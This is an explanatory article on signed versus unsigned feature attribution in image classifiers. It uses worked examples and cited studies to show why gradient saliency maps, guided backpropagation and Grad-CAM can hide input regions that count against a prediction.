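# Signed attribution and unsigned saliency: finding the input regions that oppose a prediction

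## What it means for a region to support or oppose a prediction

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class it can recognise. Feature attribution is the study of how much each part of the input contributed to one of those scores. Some parts of a photograph raise the score for "cat" and others lower it, and signed attribution methods are meant to distinguish the two. A gradient saliency map, an early tool that takes very little compute, shows where the score is sensitive to change but not whether a given change would raise or lower it.

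Evidence against an answer is easiest to see outside images. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses a simple probabilistic classifier to estimate whether a passenger on the Titanic survived. The chance for passengers in general is 32%, but the classifier gives one particular passenger 67%. Only being female raised her figure. Travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, gives a similar medical example in which sneezing and a headache count towards a prediction of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. In an image, a patch of pixels can count against a prediction in the same way as travelling third class did.

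### Score, logit and softmax

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. The last layer of such a network gives each class $c$ a raw output, the logit $S_c$, which can be any positive or negative number. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Logits of 2 and 1 for two classes give probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Each probability depends on every logit, so a patch can lower a class's probability just by raising another class's logit. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that a feature that weakly raises a class's logit can therefore receive a negative attribution when the attribution is for the probability.

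The score is whichever single number the analyst chooses to explain, such as a logit, a probability, or the difference between two logits. It need not belong to the winning class. Štrumbelj and Kononenko usually explain the predicted class, but they point out that one could explain "survival = no" instead, and then travelling third class becomes evidence in favour. The claim that a region opposes the prediction is therefore incomplete until one knows which score the region opposes.

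### Gradient, baseline and contribution

For each input value, the gradient gives the rate at which the score changes when that value increases slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates a network near a given image $I_0$ by a linear function, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at $I_0$. Each entry of $w$ has a sign, but the paper's saliency map keeps only its size, $|w|$, and for a colour image it keeps the largest size among each pixel's three colour channels. A bright pixel therefore shows that a small change there would move the score a lot, but not whether the score would go up or down. *IECLA* (2026), a paper on editing the emotional effect of images, leaves saliency methods out of its sign comparison because their maps have no signs.

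Whether a region raised or lowered the score depends on what the score is compared with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, say a comparison is needed because people assign blame for an outcome by imagining it without the thing they blame. Even a black pixel has a value, so the analyst has to choose a reference input, called a baseline, to represent a feature's absence. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, which they take to be an input where the prediction is neutral. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including the average of the data and a blurred copy of the image.

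With a baseline in hand, the contribution of a region $R$ to the score $S$ of an image $x$ is

$$S(x) - S(x \text{ with } R \text{ at its baseline values}).$$

A region with a positive contribution supports the prediction, and one with a negative contribution opposes it. A negative contribution means that the score is lower with the region's actual content than with baseline content in its place.

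The formula can also be used as a procedure. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and recorded the effect on the classifier's output. A removal test like this one replaces a region with baseline or random values and measures how the score changes.

An attribution is a method's estimate of a contribution. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation for image classifiers, and users of that method call an attribution relevance. Methods typically produce one value for each colour channel of each pixel, and the analyst sums these over a pixel or a whole region. A heatmap shows the values at their positions in the image, usually with red for positive and blue for negative. Many methods also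 aim for completeness, which means that the attributions for the whole input sum to its score minus the baseline's score. The related property in relevance propagation is called conservation.

### A linear example with four regions

This example uses an image with four regions, each represented by a single number, and a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. The bias (a constant added at the end) and the baseline's value in every region are zero, so the baseline's score is also zero.

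| Region | Weight | Value | Contribution | Score if this region is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +3 | +6 | −5 |
| B | −2 | +2 | −4 | 5 |
| C | +3 | −1 | −3 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −2 | +2 | −1 |

The score is 6 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 1. Setting B to zero raises it to 5, and setting C to zero raises it to 4, so B and C are opposing regions. Setting A or D to zero lowers it below zero, so A and D are supporting regions. The score is close to the baseline's score of 0 because the 7 points against nearly cancel the 8 points in favour. An image with little that affects the classifier could get the same score.

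B and C oppose the score in different ways. B has a positive value where the weight is negative, so it contains something that counts against the class. C has a negative value where the weight is positive. D has a negative value and a negative weight, so it supports the score. In a linear model the weights are the gradient, and sorting the regions by the sign of the weights would misclassify C and D. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) gives the same warning about gradient explanations in general, based on a different argument.

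Negative input values like those of C and D are normal. Digital images usually store brightness as values from 0 to 255, but practitioners often standardise them before training by subtracting the average over the training images and dividing by the standard deviation. If the average is 120 and the standard deviation is 60, a brightness of 60 becomes −1 and pure black becomes −2. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, so they had to add the average image back to display the pictures they generated from it. The value −1 in region C could therefore represent a patch somewhat darker than usual, in a place where brightness favours the class. The meaning of a zero baseline also varies between networks, because after standardisation zero represents the average image instead of a black one.

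### When regions interact

In the linear example, removing one region at a time is enough to measure each region's contribution. The four contributions add up to the score exactly, and B lowers the score by 4 points whatever the other regions contain. Deep networks are not linear, so the effect of one region can depend on the rest of the image.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the difficulty with a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the input (1, 1), where the score is 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), removing either feature lowers the score by 1, so the losses add up to 2, but there is only 1 to divide between the features. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value, two standard attribution methods, both give each feature ½. If only the baseline changes, to (1, 0), the first feature already equals its baseline value, so integrated gradients gives it 0 and the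 second feature 1. Sarpong and Commey accept both results as valid answers to different comparisons. That seems right, but it means that an attribution is hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

Removing one input at a time can also understate how much each input matters. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the result is still 1, so removing one value at a time suggests that neither matters. Their method instead considers every combination of known and hidden values. When both are hidden, the result has a three in four chance of being 1, and knowing both values makes it certain. The method credits each value with half of that gain, or one eighth. For nonlinear models, there is usually more than one defensible way to divide up the score, so an attribution is always an estimate that depends on the method used.

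### What would change the score, and what produced it

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, separate two questions about a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?" Their version gives each input value the square of its gradient, and these squares add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes around the image. A decomposition answers "what makes this image a car?", because its values add up to the score itself. For a linear model without a bias, and with a zero baseline, the decomposition is weight times value, as in the table above.

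The two answers can rank the same inputs in opposite order. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a model that predicts an investor's capital after ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05 \cdot x_1 + 10 \cdot x_2$$

The investor should put any additional money into the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much per dollar, however much is already in either. Suppose the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 dollars into the second, for a predicted total of 115,000 dollars. The first investment contributes 105,000 dollars of that total and the second only 10,000, because so little was invested in it. (Ancona and colleagues print the second contribution as 1,000 dollars, but this must be a slip, since ten times 1,000 is 10,000 and only that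 figure fits their total.)

Ancona and colleagues call the answer to the first question a local attribution and the answer to the second a global one. These labels can be confusing because they have other meanings elsewhere. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, use "local" for any attribution of a single prediction and "global" for importance across a whole dataset.

Increasing region C's value would raise the score by 3 points per unit, but its present value lowers the score by 3 points. Someone who wants to alter the image to raise the score, as in adversarial perturbations that fool a classifier with tiny changes, needs the first fact. Only the second shows whether C counted against the class in this image.

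### Why opposing regions matter when checking a model

Bach and colleagues present pixel-wise explanation as a way to verify a classifier's reasoning. This check needs opposing regions as well as supporting ones. When the classifier is right, the opposing regions show what counted against its answer and how narrowly the support outweighed them. They can also help explain a wrong answer by showing what lowered the score of the correct class.

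*CE-FAM* (2025), a paper that explains classifiers through concepts such as colours and objects, contains a case of the second kind. ResNet50, a widely used image network, labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. The concept "yellow", a trait of goldfinches, had a large negative contribution, presumably to the score of the correct class. When the researchers masked the yellow regions, the scores reversed and the network classified the bird correctly. An unsigned map might well have highlighted the same yellow patches, but it would not have shown that covering them would help. The paper offers this single image as a qualitative illustration, since no ground truth exists for what each concept contributed.

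Ancona and colleagues found broader evidence that ordinary inputs contain opposing content. They ranked the pixels of a handwritten digit by attribution and set them to zero one by one. Removing the pixels with negative attributions raised the target output. They also compared summed attributions with the effect of removing random sets of pixels or words, across several datasets and networks, and concluded that signed methods can identify negative evidence correctly. The results were much weaker on Inception V3, a more complex image network, where the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of the effect with low accuracy.

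A map of one image can only show opposition from what the image contains. Suppose a network recognises a class partly by the absence of some object. A typical image of that class doesn't contain the object, so no region of the map can show that the object would have lowered the score. *What is Missing?* (2026) proposes to compute attributions for the class on images from other classes as well. Where the object appears in those images, it should receive a negative attribution, although noise in the attribution method can also produce negative values.

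## Why a gradient saliency map does not show opposing regions

Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency map to locate objects, which does not require the sign of the gradient. Keeping the sign would still not be enough to find opposing regions, because the gradient describes how a change to the input would affect the prediction, while a region's contribution also depends on its current value. Some related methods lose opposing evidence by replacing negative numbers with zero during the calculation or at the end.

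### Taking the absolute value

Backpropagation, which works backwards through a network from the score to the input, gives the gradient for every colour channel of every pixel in a single pass. The saliency map keeps one number per pixel. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of an image $I$,

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

where $k$ runs over the red, green and blue channels. A pixel with gradients of +2, −3 and +0.5 gets the value 3. So does a pixel with gradients of −2, +3 and −0.5, which responds to every small change in the opposite way. More generally, the saliency map for a score $S$ is identical to the map for $-S$, although every region that supports $S$ opposes $-S$. No later processing of the map alone can recover which regions oppose the score.

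In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) treat the maximum as one of a family of norms, which combine a pixel's channel gradients into a single magnitude. They note that using a norm loses the direction of change. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of attribution methods because taking the absolute value prevents them from detecting positive and negative evidence.

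Taking the absolute value made sense for the original purpose of locating an object. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that the pixels with the largest gradients need to change least to affect the score most, and that such pixels probably lie on the object. They used the brightest pixels as a starting point for outlining the object and entered the results in a 2013 localisation competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained the network only on image labels, not object positions. *SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper on reducing noise in gradient maps, reports that taking the absolute value also gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

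Software still takes the absolute value by default. In Captum, a library for PyTorch networks, the Saliency method has an `abs` setting that is `True` by default. With `abs=False`, the method returns the signed gradient. Captum's source code takes the absolute value of each channel separately and does not take the maximum over channels, so the result has the same shape as the input. In a region with gradients of +5 and −5, the absolute values add up to 10, whereas the signed values add up to zero. Xplique's documentation page *Saliency Maps* describes a similar tool for Keras models that takes both the absolute value and the maximum over channels. The page lists no setting for keeping the sign.

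### What the sign of a gradient means

Users who keep the sign often infer too much from it. In *Meaning of positive and negative values of saliency map*, a question on the PyTorch forum, a user asks why people take the absolute value. The user thinks positive regions push the prediction towards the correct class and negative regions push it towards another. The user suggests keeping only the positive regions to find the parts of an input typical of the correct class.

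The four-region example shows what would go wrong. The model is linear, so its weights are its gradient.

| Region | Signed gradient | Absolute gradient | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 2 | +3 | +6 |
| B | −2 | 2 | +2 | −4 |
| C | +3 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| D | −1 | 1 | −2 | +2 |

In a map of absolute gradients, C is the brightest region even though it opposes the score. A and B are equally bright, although A supports the score and B opposes it. The signed gradient separates A from B but has the wrong sign for C and D. The forum user's method would keep A and C and discard B and D, even though C is evidence against the class.

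For a linear model, it is easy to work out when the two signs agree. If the score is $S(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ and $x'_i$ is the baseline value of region $i$, setting that region to its baseline changes only one term of the sum. Its contribution is therefore

$$w_i (x_i - x'_i).$$

The gradient is $w_i$. The contribution has the same sign as the gradient when the region's value is above its baseline, because the bracket is then positive, and the opposite sign when the value is below it. When the value equals the baseline, the contribution is zero however large the gradient is. In the table, the baseline is zero, and only C and D have values below it.

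Changing the baseline can change whether a region supports or opposes the score. If the baseline is −2 in every region, the contributions become +10 for A, −8 for B, +3 for C and 0 for D. C now supports the score, because its value of −1 is above the new baseline. The gradients do not depend on the baseline, so they stay the same. To determine from a gradient whether a region opposes the score relative to a particular baseline, an analyst must also know which side of that baseline the region's value is on.

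The same thing happens in photographs. *SmoothGrad* gives the example of a ball classifier. A white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient, because brightening the ball would raise the score. A dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient, because darkening it would raise the score. With a mid-grey baseline image, the rule above gives both balls a positive contribution. *SmoothGrad* suggests that the gradient's sign depending on context may be one reason absolute gradients look clearer on ImageNet. Handwritten digits in MNIST are always white on black, and there the paper takes positive gradients as a positive signal for the class.

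Samek and colleagues point out that the gradient gives, for every pixel, a direction in colour space in which the score rises or falls, but does not directly show whether a region contains evidence for or against the prediction. Ancona and colleagues draw the same distinction with their investment example.

### Separate maps for positive and negative gradients

In *A matter of attitude*, Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) propose keeping the sign by drawing two maps. The positive map shows the pixels where a higher value would raise the score of the predicted class, and the negative map shows those where a lower value would raise it. The dark ball would also appear on the negative map, so that map does not isolate the regions that oppose the prediction.

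Llorente and colleagues tested the maps by deleting pixels in order of importance and measuring how often the network kept its original prediction. They turned the deleted pixels black in one test and white in the other. They summarised each test by the area under the resulting curve, which is lower when predictions change sooner. For the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, turning pixels black gave an area of 0.23 when they ranked pixels by absolute gradient and 0.11 when they used the positive map. Turning pixels white gave 0.22 with absolute gradients and 0.12 with the negative map. The signed maps gave lower areas in all six combinations of network and dataset.

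The rule for linear models predicts this pattern. Turning a pixel black can only reduce its value, which lowers the score if the gradient is positive, while turning it white can only increase its value, which lowers the score if the gradient is negative. A grey pixel with a positive gradient therefore supports the prediction relative to black and opposes it relative to white. Ranking by absolute gradient mixes pixels that would lower the score when blackened with pixels that would raise it, so their effects partly cancel. The experiment is good evidence that the gradient's sign helps predict the effect of turning many pixels black or white. It does not test whether the sign is right for each pixel or region, or for a baseline such as a blurred image, which is brighter than the original in some places and darker in others.

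### When the gradient changes between the baseline and the image

In a nonlinear network, the gradient at the image can mislead even when the analyst knows which side of the baseline a value is on. Ancona and colleagues give a formula that explains why. They use a baseline of zero, but the formula works for any baseline $x'_i$. If only one input value changes, its contribution is

$$(x_i - x'_i) \times \text{(average gradient between } x'_i \text{ and } x_i\text{)}.$$

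A signed gradient map contains only the gradient at $x_i$, the end of that range. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the average over the range equals the gradient at the image, but in a deep network the two can differ greatly.

For example, suppose a feature lowers the score by up to 1 point and has no further effect once its value reaches 1. At a value of 3, its gradient is zero because a small change makes no difference, but its contribution relative to a value of zero is still −1. An opposing region can therefore be completely dark on a saliency map. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which presents the attribution method DeepLIFT, uses a similar case in which the gradient becomes zero once two inputs add up to more than 1.

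The gradient's sign can also change between the baseline and the input. Suppose the score is $|x - 2|$, the baseline is $x = 0$, and the input is $x = 3$. The gradient at the input is +1 and the input is above the baseline, which together suggest a positive contribution. But moving $x$ from 0 to 3 lowers the score from 2 to 1, so the contribution is −1.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

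Two other methods produce maps that resemble gradient maps but discard negative signals inside the network. Both change how the backward pass treats the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero.

When backpropagation computes a true gradient, each ReLU receives a signal from the layer above. The signal passes through if the ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the image. Otherwise the ReLU's output was zero and a small change in its input would not have affected that output, so the signal stops. The sign of the signal does not affect whether it passes.

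Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* presents deconvolution, which runs a network's operations in reverse to show which pattern in an image activated a given unit. A ReLU's outputs are never negative, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted their reconstruction of those outputs to be non-negative too, so they applied a ReLU to the backward signal, which lets only positive values pass. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the procedure is otherwise equivalent to computing a gradient.

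Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions in a method called guided backpropagation. A signal passes only if both it and the ReLU's original input are positive. They wanted sharper pictures of what units in the higher layers respond to, and noted that the result is not a true gradient. The table shows the signal each method passes on in four cases.

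| Original input to the ReLU | Signal from the layer above | True gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| +2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opposing evidence disappears in the second row. The unit was active, and a stronger response from it would have lowered the score, but deconvolution and guided backpropagation both discard this negative gradient. Springenberg and colleagues did so intentionally, to block signals from neurons that reduce the activation they were visualising.

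Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two inputs. When the first input is fixed above 1, the output falls steadily as the second rises from zero, until the output reaches zero. At input values of 3 and 1, the output is 1, and removing the second input would raise it to 2. The second input therefore contributes −1, and its gradient is also −1. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both assign it zero, because the signal passed back to its ReLU is negative. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* also warns that both methods can fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a clear drawback, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a broader survey, considers neither method suitable for finding such features.

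The finished map may still contain negative numbers. After the signal passes the last ReLU on its way back, it goes through the first layer's filters, which have both positive and negative weights. A negative value in the map can therefore come from a positive signal multiplied by a negative filter weight. It is not the opposing evidence that the method discarded earlier.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also lose some supporting evidence. If a region suppresses a unit that would otherwise lower the score, the region supports the prediction. The true gradient is positive in this case because the two negative effects multiply, but these two methods stop the signal at the first negative step.

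Samek and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a network that recognises handwritten digits, using an image of a 3 to examine which regions supported or opposed the answer 9. Layer-wise relevance propagation marked the upper left in blue, as opposing the 9, because the stroke that would close the loop of a 9 is missing there. It marked the lower left in red, as supporting the 9, because neither digit has a stroke there. Deconvolution could not show which regions opposed the 9.

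Deconvolution can still be useful for finding important regions. In another experiment, Samek and colleagues replaced regions of photographs with random values, starting with those that each method ranked highest, and measured how far the class score fell. Relevance propagation did best on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution. Ranking by gradient size did worse than both, and on one dataset worse than a random order. The test covered only the 100 highest-ranked regions of each image, so it provides little evidence of how well the methods identified opposing regions.

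Guided backpropagation is also poorly suited to comparing evidence for different classes, because its maps can look nearly the same for each class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the two classes' maps are very similar. When people were shown a map for one of two objects in an image, they identified the object correctly 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53% with deconvolution. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) cites earlier work in which randomising a network's later layers left such maps unchanged. If a map hardly depends on the class, it cannot show that the dog counts against "cat".

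### Grad-CAM and its negated gradients

Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, calculates positive and negative values and removes the negative ones at the end. It works with the feature maps of a late layer, each of which records how strongly the network detected some pattern at each position on a coarse grid. For a feature map $A^k$, the method averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions to get a weight:

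$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and applies a ReLU:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose two feature maps have weights of +0.5 and −1. At a position where their values are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and the saliency map shows 1. At a position where their values are 1 and 3, the weighted sum is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and the saliency map shows zero. A position where the network detected nothing would also show zero.

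Before the final ReLU, the sum is a rough estimate of a signed contribution. The feature maps have already passed through a ReLU, so their values are never below zero. If zero is the baseline, then by the rule for linear models, a positive value with a negative weight makes a negative contribution. The estimate is rough because the network's later layers may not be linear and the method uses one average gradient for each whole feature map.

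Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they were interested only in features with a positive influence on the class. They expected positions with negative values to belong to other categories in the image. Without the ReLU, they found that the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately. Removing negative values is therefore reasonable when the aim is to locate an object, but it also removes the regions that may have counted against the class.

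The same paper describes a way to get them back, which it calls counterfactual explanations. The method reverses the sign of the gradient before calculating the weights and leaves everything else unchanged. All the weights change sign, so the new map is

$$\text{ReLU}\left(-\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right).$$

In the example, the weights become −0.5 and +1, so the first position is now zero and the second is 2.5. The new map contains exactly what the original ReLU removed, and subtracting it from the original map gives the full signed sum. Reversing the sign of the gradient would not change a gradient saliency map, because the map uses the gradient's absolute value.

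Selvaraju and colleagues write that removing the concepts in the highlighted regions would make the network more confident in the class. They illustrate this with "cat" and "dog" maps of one photograph. A removal test could check the claim. The grid is also coarse, at 14 by 14 positions in the networks they describe. Supporting and opposing features at the same position can cancel, so a small opposing detail may not appear on either map.

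### Which methods this applies to

No gradient saliency map can distinguish opposing regions from supporting ones. The signed gradient does give the right sign for a linear model when every value is above its baseline, and it may do so for a network that is almost linear between the baseline and the input.

These limitations do not apply to every method that uses gradients. Wang and colleagues group saliency maps, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients together, but integrated gradients and gradient times input keep the sign and take the input's value into account. Ancona and colleagues proved that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation and one version of DeepLIFT are equivalent to multiplying a modified gradient by the input and by the input's difference from the baseline, respectively. Both can give negative attributions, although other versions of relevance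 propagation keep only positive values.

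## Mistakes that unsigned maps invite, and when magnitude is enough

People often assume that the bright regions of an unsigned map are the evidence the model relied on. This assumption can lead to four mistakes, each of which a simple check can catch. The sign matters less for other purposes, such as finding an object in a photograph, and discarding it sometimes gives better results.

### Taking an opposing region for the reason

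In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) describe a network they trained to sort messages from online discussion groups by topic. The network correctly assigned one message to the medical group. Layer-wise relevance propagation marked words such as "sickness" and "discomfort" as supporting this answer, and "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as opposing it, because those words suggest the group about space. Sensitivity analysis cannot make this distinction because it uses only the size of the gradient. If "astronaut" is bright on a sensitivity map, a reader might conclude that the word supported the medical answer, when it counted against it.

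A bright region may also provide no evidence for the class. The same paper describes a network's correctly classified photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map would highlight the flowers, even though they don't suggest a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the bird and probably raise the score. Whether the flowers oppose the prediction depends on the baseline, since a grey patch in their place would hide the rooster just as well.

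If the score rises when the analyst covers a bright region, that region was opposing the prediction. In the four-region example, region C is the brightest on the map of absolute gradients, but setting it to zero raises the score from 1 to 4. A bright region that looks typical of a competing class is also suspicious. Networks can learn odd associations, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the region opposes the prediction, but it is a good reason to run a removal test.

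### The same map for opposite answers

Suppose a network examines a scan and produces one number, $f$. A positive value means "tumour" and a negative value means "no tumour", so the scores for the two answers are $f$ and $-f$. For every pixel $x_i$,

$$\left|\frac{\partial (-f)}{\partial x_i}\right| = \left|-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

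An unsigned saliency map is the same for "tumour" and "no tumour", so a doctor who sees a bright patch cannot tell whether the patch raised or lowered the network's score for "tumour".

Explaining the probabilities instead does not help. The probabilities of two classes add to 1, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Their gradients are therefore opposites, so their absolute gradients are identical. This is true even if the network has a separate logit for each class, although the maps for the two logits can differ.

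With more than two classes, the maps need not be identical, but some methods come close. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and made two maps of each, one for the class that VGG16 ranked most likely and one for the class it ranked least likely. For guided backpropagation, the correlation between the two maps was close to 1 at every layer they examined. For one photograph, the top class was Cardigan Welsh corgi and the bottom class was black widow spider. If the map looks the same for both classes, it cannot explain why the network chose the corgi.

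By contrast, methods that add up signed values across channels produced two maps with a negative correlation, so places high on one tended to be low on the other. Rebuffi and colleagues had hoped for a correlation near zero, because the least likely class is not in the picture and its map should be uninformative. But a negative correlation is reasonable for signed evidence, since whatever suggests a corgi may well count against a spider.

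*Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports a similar result for two classes present in the same photograph. The researchers made a guided backpropagation map for each class, reduced every pixel to on or off, and found that nearly all pixels matched between the maps. This measure may exaggerate the similarity, because it also counts pixels that are off in both maps, and those could be most of the image. The paper also points out that each map is usually rescaled separately before display, which hides any remaining difference in strength.

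Maps for different classes can legitimately overlap. *CASE* (2025), a paper on class-sensitive explanations, notes that the same feature can have a positive gradient for several classes. Fur, for instance, might support both "cat" and "dog". To check whether a map explains why the model preferred one answer to another, the analyst can make a second map for the opposite answer, or for the runner-up, and compare the two on the same colour scale. If they match, neither explains the preference.

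### Misdiagnosing a wrong prediction

When a classifier makes a mistake, an unsigned map doesn't show whether a bright region is evidence that misled the classifier or evidence for the right answer that other regions outweighed.

Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a bird to the wrong species. The score is the logit of the correct species minus the logit of the species the network chose, which is −2. For simplicity, the model is linear, and the baseline's score is zero. The table shows two sets of contributions with the same score and the same unsigned values.

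| Region | Unsigned value | Contribution if the head was outweighed | Contribution if the head misled the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | +4 | −4 |
| Wing | 2 | −2 | +2 |
| Tail | 2 | −2 | +2 |
| Branch | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 10 | −2 | −2 |

The head is the brightest region either way, and someone looking at the unsigned map would probably blame it. That is correct if the head misled the network, but if the network read the head correctly and other regions outweighed it, the problem lies in the wing, the tail and the branch. Covering the head distinguishes the two cases, because the score falls to −6 if the head was outweighed but rises to +2, correcting the prediction, if the head misled the network. The yellow patches on the indigo bunting in *CE-FAM* were also misleading evidence.

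The table uses the difference between two logits because a wrong prediction always involves at least two classes. Llorente and colleagues point out that brightening a pixel can raise the correct class's score and still make the prediction worse, if it raises another class's score more. An unsigned map for the correct class doesn't show whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers that class's score, or how it affects the other class.

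A diagnosis drawn from an unsigned map is suspect if the opposite diagnosis would sound just as plausible. For example, the same map fits both "the network focused on the head, so the head confused it" and "the network focused on the head, but not enough."

### Adding up unsigned values over a region

Analysts often compare regions by adding up pixel values, and the result depends on whether they take absolute values before or after summing. Suppose a region has 100 pixels whose contributions alternate between +1 and −1. The absolute values add up to 100, but the signed values add up to 0. In a linear model, replacing the whole region with the baseline would not change the score. A smaller region with 20 pixels that each contribute +1 has an unsigned total of 20, but replacing it would lower the score by 20, so ranking by unsigned total puts the two regions in the wrong order.

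The net value can also hide effects that cancel. The alternating region has a net of zero, but replacing only its 50 positive pixels would lower the score by 50. Calculating both the unsigned total and the net value is worthwhile, because a large gap between them reveals this cancellation.

The unsigned total does answer a different question. If the 100 alternating values are gradients, and someone may change each pixel by up to 0.01 in either direction, the largest possible increase in the score is about

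$$0.01 \times \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right| = 0.01 \times 100 = 1.$$

Brightening the pixels in a region that have positive gradients and darkening those with negative gradients would raise the score. If the gradients sum to zero, brightening every pixel by 0.01 would not change the score, because the effects would cancel. The unsigned total therefore measures how sensitive the score is to a carefully chosen change in the region, not what the region contributed.

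The same problem affects tests of attribution methods. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes tests that measure how much of a map's total value lies inside an outline of the object. Researchers often square each colour channel's values before adding them up. A pixel with channel values of +1, −3 and +1 has a net value of −1, but its squared values add up to 11, so the test counts slight evidence against the class as strong evidence for it.

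The paper proposes a measure that handles the two signs separately. A map scores higher when its positive values fall inside an outline drawn by experts and its negative values fall outside it. Separating the signs is an improvement, but the measure assumes that opposing evidence lies outside the object. A map that correctly marked the bunting's yellow patches as opposing would score lower, because the patches are on the bird.

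### Why absolute gradients can give clearer maps

Dropping the sign makes sense when the aim is to find an object, because objects in photographs can be lighter or darker than their backgrounds, so their gradients can have either sign, as with the two balls in *SmoothGrad*. Taking the absolute value makes both balls bright on the map. This may be why absolute gradients worked better in the paper's comparison on ImageNet but not on MNIST.

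The maps were compared by eye because there was no ground truth to score them against, and part of the difference may have come from how the maps were drawn. Llorente and colleagues note that when software rescales signed gradients to fit a single brightness scale, a gradient of zero ends up in the middle. Pixels that have no effect then appear moderately bright. Absolute gradients avoid this because zero is always the darkest value.

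Rebuffi and colleagues found that gradient maps located objects more accurately when the sign of the gradient was dropped. They used the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest point on a map falls on or within 15 pixels of an object of the chosen class. They tried several layers of each network and reported the result from the best one. With ResNet50, maps made from the largest absolute gradient across channels were correct 83.9% of the time, compared with 80.0% for maps made by summing the signed gradients. With VGG16, the figures were 86.6% and 76.8%.

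However, a third calculation kept the sign and did as well or better. It multiplied each channel's gradient by the channel's value before summing, and it scored 90.2% with ResNet50 and 86.4% with VGG16. The signed gradient may have done poorly because it leaves out the values that determine a contribution, not because signs are unhelpful for finding objects.

### Guided AbsoluteGrad

Huang and Liu (2024) make a stronger case for magnitude in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*. They argue that large negative gradients show important features just as large positive ones do, and that methods lose information when they discard negative gradients or let them cancel positive ones.

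Guided AbsoluteGrad builds on SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to several copies of an image and averages the resulting gradients. If a pixel's gradients in four copies are +2, −2, +2 and −2, SmoothGrad's average is 0. Guided AbsoluteGrad takes the absolute values first, so its average is 2. It then calculates the variance of each pixel's gradient across the copies. The 15% of pixels with the highest variance keep their full value, and the method multiplies every other pixel's value by its variance, which is meant to suppress noise.

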